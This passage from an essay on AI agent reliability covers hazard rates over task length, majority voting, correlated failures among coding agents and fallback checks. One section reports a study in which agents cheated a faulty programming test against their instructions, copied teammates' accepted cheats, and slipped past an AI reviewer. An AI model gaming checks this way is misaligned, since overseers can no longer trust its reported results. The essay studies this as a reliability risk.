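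Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results, and they fitted about as well as METR's curves despite having one fewer parameter. He did not test the fit formally, and called for someone to do so.

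If the model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. He also noted that the human curve combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

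Difficulty for an AI may not rise evenly with the time a task takes a human, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a longer task adds little risk, so the hazard per minute appears to fall.

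### The case for a declining hazard

Hamilton (2026) analysed this more formally with the Weibull distribution, which covers all three parts of the bathtub curve. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 for Ord's constant hazard and below 1 for a declining one. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, with recent models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. He took this to mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later, and that this effect is stronger in people than in models. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human one.

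After this result, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. He changed his mind because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well.

However, the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven language models and worse for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. Hamilton also warned that the effects of task length and difficulty cannot be separated in these data, because tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder.

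### Easy and hard tasks with constant hazards

A hazard curve can decline across a set of tasks even if no single task's hazard does. Suppose that, at every task length, half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.2% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 5% per minute.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
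|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 61% | 79% | 2.0% |
| 60 minutes | 89% | 5% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 240 minutes | 62% | 0% | 31% | 0.2% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than 90%, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. It falls because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Similarly, the hazard of a shipment of machines falls as its weak units fail and the stronger ones remain.

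Statisticians call such a hidden difference frailty. Here, it is a difference in difficulty that makes agents more likely to fail at some tasks than at others of the same length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much it undermines the argument for declining hazards.

Zhao proved that when METR's curve has a steepness b of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. Tasks with rising hazards can also produce it if their difficulty varies enough. In Zhao's frailty model, each task's difficulty multiplies a common hazard, and any Weibull shape k at or above b can produce the curve. Similarly, a Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 shows only that the hazard within each task has a shape of at least 0.6, so it could be declining (0.6), constant (1) or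 rising (2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which an analyst could easily mistake for a strongly declining hazard.

If a model's published 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, then b is at most 1, and constant and rising hazards both remain possible. METR's figures for GPT-5 give a ratio of 18%, so b is below 1. But the result depends on how the analyst fits the curve. Zhao's fit to an older release of METR's data put GPT-5's b at 1.11, which in the frailty model is compatible only with a rising hazard. In the newer release, only one of the 20 models that Zhao analysed had a b above 1.

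### How repeated runs add information

Running each task more than once reveals some of the differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length had the same chance of success, far more of them would have had mixed results.

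Agreement between runs also helps show how the hazard behaves within a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in two runs of one task is as hard as succeeding in one run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long, because the agent is exposed to the same hazard for the same total time. The probability that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed (its pass^2) should therefore equal the probability that one run of a 60-minute task succeeds. In the mixture above, both are 47%.

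With a rising hazard, the later minutes carry more risk, so the single task doesn't need to be as long. In general, the equivalent length is

2^(1/k) × t

For a 30-minute task, the equivalent length is 42 minutes if k is 2 and 71 minutes if k is 0.8. An analyst can find this length from the data and calculate k from it without knowing how difficulty varies between tasks. But the method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

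If the hazard is constant, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose work Zhao discusses, found that in METR's data the ordinary horizon was on average only 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run length. In the frailty model, that ratio implies a rising hazard with a shape parameter of about 1.6.

### The same steps in a longer task

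This conclusion depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work would be on its own. For example, the first half hour of an hour-long task must be as hard as a half-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task has only one length.

Zhao tested the assumption on a task that comes in two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The shorter version was the first half of the longer one, and a program could check every step. Zhao generated 100 tasks and ran each eight times at each length.

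In the pilot experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48, even though those first 24 steps were identical. The model did worse on the longer version of 65 tasks, better on 17 and equally well on 18. Three further experiments with new tasks confirmed the effect.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in success on the shared steps |
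|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Separating the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B failed little more often at the start of a 48-step task than at the start of a 24-step task. The difference appeared mostly on steps 19 to 24, where the failure rate was 1.8% in the 24-step task and 13.4% in the 48-step task.

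To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first 24 answers. The longer lists accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, although they added just 144 tokens to the prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and asking for more answers also seemed to contribute. Part of gpt-oss-20b's drop came from 69 runs at the longer length that gave no readable answer, but the drop would still have been at least 22.8 points if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps.

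The experiments also provide direct evidence of a rising hazard that doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. If the hazard in a 48-step task never rose, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was below that square by an average of 49.5 percentage points, so at least some of the tasks must have become riskier in their second half.

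These results cover only two models and one kind of arithmetic, so they are limited evidence about agents, which rarely receive all their inputs at the start. The results do show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when the shared steps are identical. METR's tasks don't share identical steps, so there is less reason to expect the assumption to hold for them.

### What METR's data can support

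Zhao then applied the method of repeated runs to METR's records. No model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard in any version of the main analysis. This result removes the support for declining hazards that the Weibull fits seemed to provide, but it doesn't prove that hazards never decline.

The evidence for rising hazards is mixed. Zhao separately analyzed the most capable models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. One version of the analysis compared only runs launched at different times, because runs launched together might share a technical problem that would make their outcomes match too often and exaggerate the rise. This version pointed to rising hazards for all five of these models in the older release of the data, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer release. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer release but kept only tasks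 that people had been timed on, the results no longer pointed to rising hazards for any of the ten models tested.

Even if success clearly fell faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts, there would be two possible explanations. Agents might become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because errors build up, or longer tasks might be harder from the start, for instance because they come with more files to read. Zhao proved that data on final outcomes is usually not enough to tell these explanations apart, however many runs there are.

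A benchmark could separate the effect of accumulated errors from the effect of long inputs by using tasks that share the same opening but differ in length, and checking whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. The distinction matters to developers because the remedies differ. If errors build up, the agent needs a better way to recover. If long inputs are the problem, it might help to show the agent only what it needs for the next step.

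### Errors step by step

Studies that record every step avoid some of these problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of simple operations, along with the plan and knowledge they needed, so that errors could come only from carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the sequence went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes when the text already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but having a model reason before answering reduced it.

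Calculating the chance of completing 100 steps without an error as 0.99¹⁰⁰ assumes that errors are independent. With self-conditioning, one error makes the next more likely, so an agent that has made a mistake is more likely to make another than its average error rate suggests. This matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, because when a single error causes failure, later errors don't change the outcome.

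Hazards can also appear to fall in step-by-step data. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. In 84,540 episodes of 20 steps, agents based on eight mostly small models could claim a reward at any step or hold out for a larger one. About 6% claimed it at the first step, and another 11% did so over the remaining steps, or less than 1% per step. But some models tended to give in early, and agents told to act as children gave more impulsive reasons than those told to act as older adults, so the overall decline may partly reflect the departure of impatient agents. This would be another case of frailty, among agents instead of tasks.

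*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to conversations in which a user puts a model under pressure. It covers 36,951 turns from nine models and treats the first inconsistent answer as the failure. Survival analysis can also use conversations that ended without a failure, because they show that the model lasted at least that long.

The standard Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. Li and colleagues found that important measures of conversational drift violated this assumption. For example, an abrupt change of topic might be much more dangerous early in a conversation than late. Models in which a risk factor speeds up or slows the approach to failure gave better predictions. Zhao's frailty model also assumes proportional hazards, with difficulty as the multiplier,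 so it may be too simple for some agent tasks.

### Time horizons and high-reliability work

The shape of the curve matters most for work that needs a high success rate. Under a Weibull curve, an agent's horizon at success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × [ln(p)/ln(0.5)]^(1/k)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. For a success rate of 99%, the term in brackets is 0.0145. With a constant hazard (k = 1), the 99% horizon is 60 × 0.0145 minutes, or 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it is about 3 seconds. The last row of the table uses METR's type of curve, with its steepness chosen to match the Weibull curve at a success rate of 80%.

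| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 5 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, b = 0.73 | 9 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 27% |

The last two curves would be hard to tell apart with ordinary test results, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two and their 99.9% horizons by more than four. Ord put the gap at a factor of 20 for the 99% horizon in Hamilton's fits to real data, and concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". The 99.9% horizons in the table are shorter than almost any task a person could do, so the formulas are no longer useful at that level.

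Zhao's argument does not remove this uncertainty. These horizons depend on the success curve for the whole set of tasks, whatever the hazard within each one, and there is too little data at high success rates to show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon for this reason. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

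An average over many tasks may also be the wrong figure for a particular job. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour might succeed every time at one hour-long job and fail every time at another. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found that when these differences are taken into account, the 80% horizon varies by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task or to the average over all tasks.

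Horizons from benchmarks may not apply to ordinary work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he extrapolated from METR's results using a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so one would expect a shorter horizon in real work.

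A company that needs 99% reliability should therefore test the agent on the job itself. By the 3/n bound, this takes about 300 successful runs in a row. The agent's 50% horizon can help the company decide which jobs are worth testing, but it cannot replace the test.

The company may also be able to split the job into shorter parts. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its failure rate returned to the level of the short task. Suppose an agent with 99% success per step divides a 100-step job into ten equal parts, and a perfect check after each part lets it retry a failed part once. Each part has a 90.4% chance of succeeding the first time. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the agent completes the whole job 91% of the time, compared with 37% without the checks and retries.

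## Redundancy and failures that happen together

A spare that fails whenever the main component does adds cost but no reliability.

### Two-out-of-three voting

Voting is the usual form of redundancy for components that can give wrong answers instead of simply stopping. Three components respond to the same demand, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. Together,

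P(at least two wrong) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.1 this is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, so voting removes almost three quarters of the failures. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.0003, 34 times lower than for one component.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which wrong components all give the same wrong answer. If two components give different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the system can stop and ask for help. Voting makes errors more likely when each component is wrong more than half the time. For p = 0.6, the formula gives an error probability of 0.648.

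### The floor under redundancy

Components often share a power supply, a design or a maintenance crew, so one cause can disable them all. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that hits every component at once, and that the rest are independent. For two-out-of-three voting, the failure probability is then about

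βp + 3q² − 2q³, where q = (1 − β)p

| Failure probability of each component | Voting, independent failures | Voting, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |

The common cause makes little difference when components are poor, but it causes nearly every remaining failure when they are good. Voting can't reduce the system's failure probability below βp, so if a tenth of failures have a common cause, the system can never be more than ten times as reliable as one component. Adding a fourth or fifth component doesn't lower this limit, because the common cause disables those too.

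In the model, a common cause makes either all the redundant components fail or none of them. That is reasonable for a power cut but not for a difficult question, which two AI models might get wrong and a third get right.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote on the programs' outputs. In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee showed why it is too optimistic to expect teams to make different mistakes just because they work separately.

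Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In practice, the programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate.

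Suppose three programs decide each output by majority vote, and a fifth of inputs are hard. Each program fails on a hard input half the time, independently of the others, and never fails on an easy one, so it fails on 10% of all inputs. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three programs fail is also a half, so the vote fails on 10% of inputs too, no better than a single program. If the failures were independent across all inputs, the vote would fail on only 2.8%.

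Littlewood and Miller replied that teams could do better by deliberately using different methods. Programs written with methods A and B have different difficulty functions, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If method A fails on half of one fifth of the inputs, and method B fails on half of a different fifth, each method fails on 10% of inputs but the two never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs.

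In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same formula to a model that writes software and another that tests it. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which flaws get past both models by the rate expected if the models failed independently. Suppose the first model puts a security flaw in 5% of its programs, and the tester misses 20% of flaws from other sources. With independent failures, flaws would escape in 1% of programs. If the tester instead misses 60% of the first model's flaws, they escape in 3% of programs, and the ratio is 3.

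Verification standards usually judge a tester's independence by its organisation, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two companies can be independent in all these respects and still license the same model. Builders and testers based on the same model may share blind spots, but Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

### Forty-eight programs written by agents

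In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities separately wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, largely because of a few kinds of mistake in the geometry.

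In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They ran 23 models through five coding agents and asked each for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, the same requirement as in 1986. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

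Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

The main mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake seldom causes a failure, so an acceptance test can easily miss it. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, as many of these did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

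Ron and colleagues next formed every possible group of three programs and worked out how often the majority would have failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, each at the average rate of 387 per million, the voting formula would give about 0.45 failures per million. The actual figure is almost 300 times as high.

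Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The worst version accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 each. The shared mistake explains nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If they all share the same 419 failing inputs, any group with at least two of them would also fail 419 times. This describes 5,406 of the 17,296 groups, so the shared mistake would cause an average of 131 failures across all groups.

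Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. It is good evidence that voting protects against an unusually bad program, but voting gave much weaker protection against the mistake most faulty programs shared. All the accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, passed every test, so a developer who happened to choose Codex would have needed no vote. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

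### How much different models help

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the expected gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely only from 88% to 91%.

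The table shows how the result for groups of three depended on what the programs had in common.

| Feature | Share of expected gain if all three have it in common | Share if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helps most, and rewording the prompt hardly helps at all. Some pairs of models worked better than others. Groups of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the expected gain. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems on which its programs had passed the basic tests. The best pair reached 97%.

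Failures that look different can have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. An engineer who compared only the lists of failed tests would have overestimated the programs' diversity.

The same pattern appears outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

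Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was only 75%, so Manrique and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that it does not help. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. But the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the models' errors were independent, since 15 independent models with that average score would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

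When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some questions were hard for every model for a simple reason. For example, when a question asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, adding more models would not have supplied the missing document.

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure different errors. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because strong models agree whenever they are both right. Measuring which models fail together would be a better approach, but it normally takes a large set of questions with known answers.

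Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how similar models' responses are without needing known answers. They collect 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and calculate how much smaller two models' responses become when compressed together rather than separately. Responses with similar patterns compress well together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they repeat the calculation with the characters in random order.

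Models whose responses had less structure in common gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose diverse groups of five models. These groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method is easy to apply, but it removed only about a tenth of the wrong majorities.

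### Different models, same evidence

Even models with completely different weaknesses will fail together if they rely on the same false information. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database, and two of three reviewers must approve. All three check the same monitoring service, which reports no activity although three queries are running. Each reviewer may reason correctly and still approve the deletion.

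*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulates reviews of this kind. Each reviewer has a fixed chance of approving an unsafe action after seeing faulty evidence, and one source of evidence is faulty in each trial.

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, one shared source | 97.3% |
| Three different models, one shared source | 96.8% |
| Three copies of one model, three separate sources | 6.7% |
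| Three different models, three separate sources | 6.7% |

When the reviewers shared a source, voting made the group more likely than a single reviewer to approve an unsafe action. For one kind of fault, each reviewer had a 94% chance of approving the action, and for p = 0.94 the voting formula gives a 99% chance that the group approves it.

The simulation's results follow from its assumptions and were not measured on real models. It leaves out any weaknesses that copies of one model share, so the identical figures in the last two rows do not show that using different models is unnecessary. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that using different models helps. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models but do not report results from them.

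Based on the simulation, He and Yu recommend finding the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of the five use the same source, that number is one. Adding reviewers doesn't raise it unless the company also requires more approvals, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves. The count also depends on how far back the company traces its information, since two monitoring services that look separate may read the same database.

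### A million steps without an error

Voting can still be very effective when errors are close to random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. By the series formula, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

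Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. It collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle. The table uses p = 0.999.

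| Required lead k | Chance of solving the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and MAKER solved the puzzle without error. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

Several features of the puzzle make this possible:

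- **The plan is known.** Each prompt includes a strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model has to carry out a rule, not discover one.
- **Each step needs little information.** The positions of the disks and the previous move are enough, so the model never has to read a long log that contains its own earlier mistakes.
- **The votes are easy to count.** Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, and ordinary software can check whether two answers match.
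- **The model is usually right, and its errors are mostly random.** In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times.
- **Wrong answers do no harm before the vote.** MAKER can ask again as often as it likes because a disk moves only after the vote.

Even in this puzzle, errors were not completely independent. Some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and accepting them produced more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding such answers and asking again.

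A single hard enough step could have spoiled the whole run. If the model chose the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, the right move would win the vote only 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to five would lower this to 12%, because more votes make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, even when it is wrong.

Few jobs have all these features. An online shop could have several copies of its refund agent vote on a payment before making it, but if the shop's policy is ambiguous, all the copies may misread it in the same way. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, because their aim was to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the agents also decide how to divide the work.

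MAKER's voters never see each other's answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes MAKER's success to combining small steps with a check at each one, but excludes debates between agents from its theory. In a debate, an agent can be confident, persuasive and wrong, and the others may adopt its mistake.

### Failures that spread

Errors can also pass from one component to the next. If a driverless car's object detector misses a cyclist, the module that follows moving objects may lose track of the cyclist too. Triggering models describe this by letting each error in one module raise the hazard in another for a while. A common form is

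λ(t) = μ + α Σ exp(−γ(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the tracking module's hazard, μ is the rate of errors that arise in the module itself, and the tᵢ are the times of earlier detection errors. Each detection error raises the hazard by α, and γ sets how quickly the effect fades. On average, one detection error causes α/γ tracking errors. Pan and colleagues cite Pan et al. (2024), a simulation study by a different team, as an example of this approach to perception errors.

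These models help engineers decide which module to fix. Suppose the tracker makes 0.5 errors an hour by itself, the detector makes 10, and each detection error causes 0.3 tracking errors on average. The tracker will make 3.5 errors an hour, 3 of which start in the detector. Perfecting the tracker's own software would prevent only one in seven tracking errors.

When errors in a network can trigger further errors, the total depends on n, the average number of errors that each one triggers directly. If n is below 1, a single initial error leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) errors, including itself, which is 2 for n = 0.5 and 10 for n = 0.9. If n is above 1, errors can spread to most of the network.

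Pan and colleagues relate the danger of AI agents failing together to how the agents are connected. A long chain of agents can lose facts through repeated summaries. If every agent reports to one coordinator, the coordinator's mistakes reach them all. When all the agents read each other's messages, they may reinforce a false consensus.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how reward hacking spreads between agents. Reward hacking is a failure in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

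Only 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, 58% cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, compared with 17% when the record contained none. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

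Catching the cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly all the cheats carried a "rejected" label in the record. Even so, 34% of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. They could still see code in the record that passed the faulty test.

The effect could also carry over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. Cheating fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so starting a new conversation may remove most of the effect.

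Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other differences between the two groups could explain part of that gap, because most of the cheating neighbours were not planted. The team experiments are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating, because in many of them Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

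Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such failures start in ordinary use. They do show how quickly contact between agents can destroy the benefit of voting. If three agents each cheat independently on 4% of tasks, a majority cheats on about 0.5% of them. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats on 94% of tasks, a majority cheats on 99%.

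Pan and colleagues recommend keeping agents' judgments separate until there is a good reason to combine them, and interrupting the work if the agents keep relying on one source. Vaid's experiment with the reviewer suggests also removing rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it.

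## Detecting failures and falling back

Voting hides a failure by overriding the faulty output. Fault tolerance can also work in four steps: detect the failure, contain the damage, switch to a fallback and recover. Suppose an online shop's payment service crashes. The refund agent receives an error message (detection) and stops sending payments (containment). Staff pay urgent refunds by hand (fallback) until engineers have restarted the service and cleared the queue (recovery).

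A system must detect a failure before it can fall back. A crash is easy to detect because the agent gets an error message or no reply. A wrong answer from a language model is harder to detect because it usually reads as fluently as a right one, so the system may deliver it without anyone noticing. Fault tolerance in learned systems is therefore limited by detection coverage, the share of failures that a check catches before they take effect.

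### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a model fails on 5% of demands. A check catches 90% of the failures but also flags 10% of the good answers. Every flagged demand goes to a fallback, such as a staff member, which fails on 2% of the demands it receives.

Out of 10,000 demands, the model fails on 500. The check flags 450 of these failures, along with 950 of the 9,500 good answers, so 1,400 demands (14%) go to the fallback. The fallback fails on 28 of them, and the check misses the model's other 50 failures, so users receive 78 failures. That is about 0.8% of demands, compared with 5% without the check.

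If p is the model's failure rate, c the detection coverage, a the false-alarm rate and r the fallback's failure rate, then

Delivered failures = p(1 − c) + r[pc + (1 − p)a]

The first term represents failures the check misses, and the second represents the fallback's own failures. The table varies the coverage and holds the other inputs fixed.

| Detection coverage | Demands sent to the fallback | Delivered failures |
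|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 14.5% | 0.3% |

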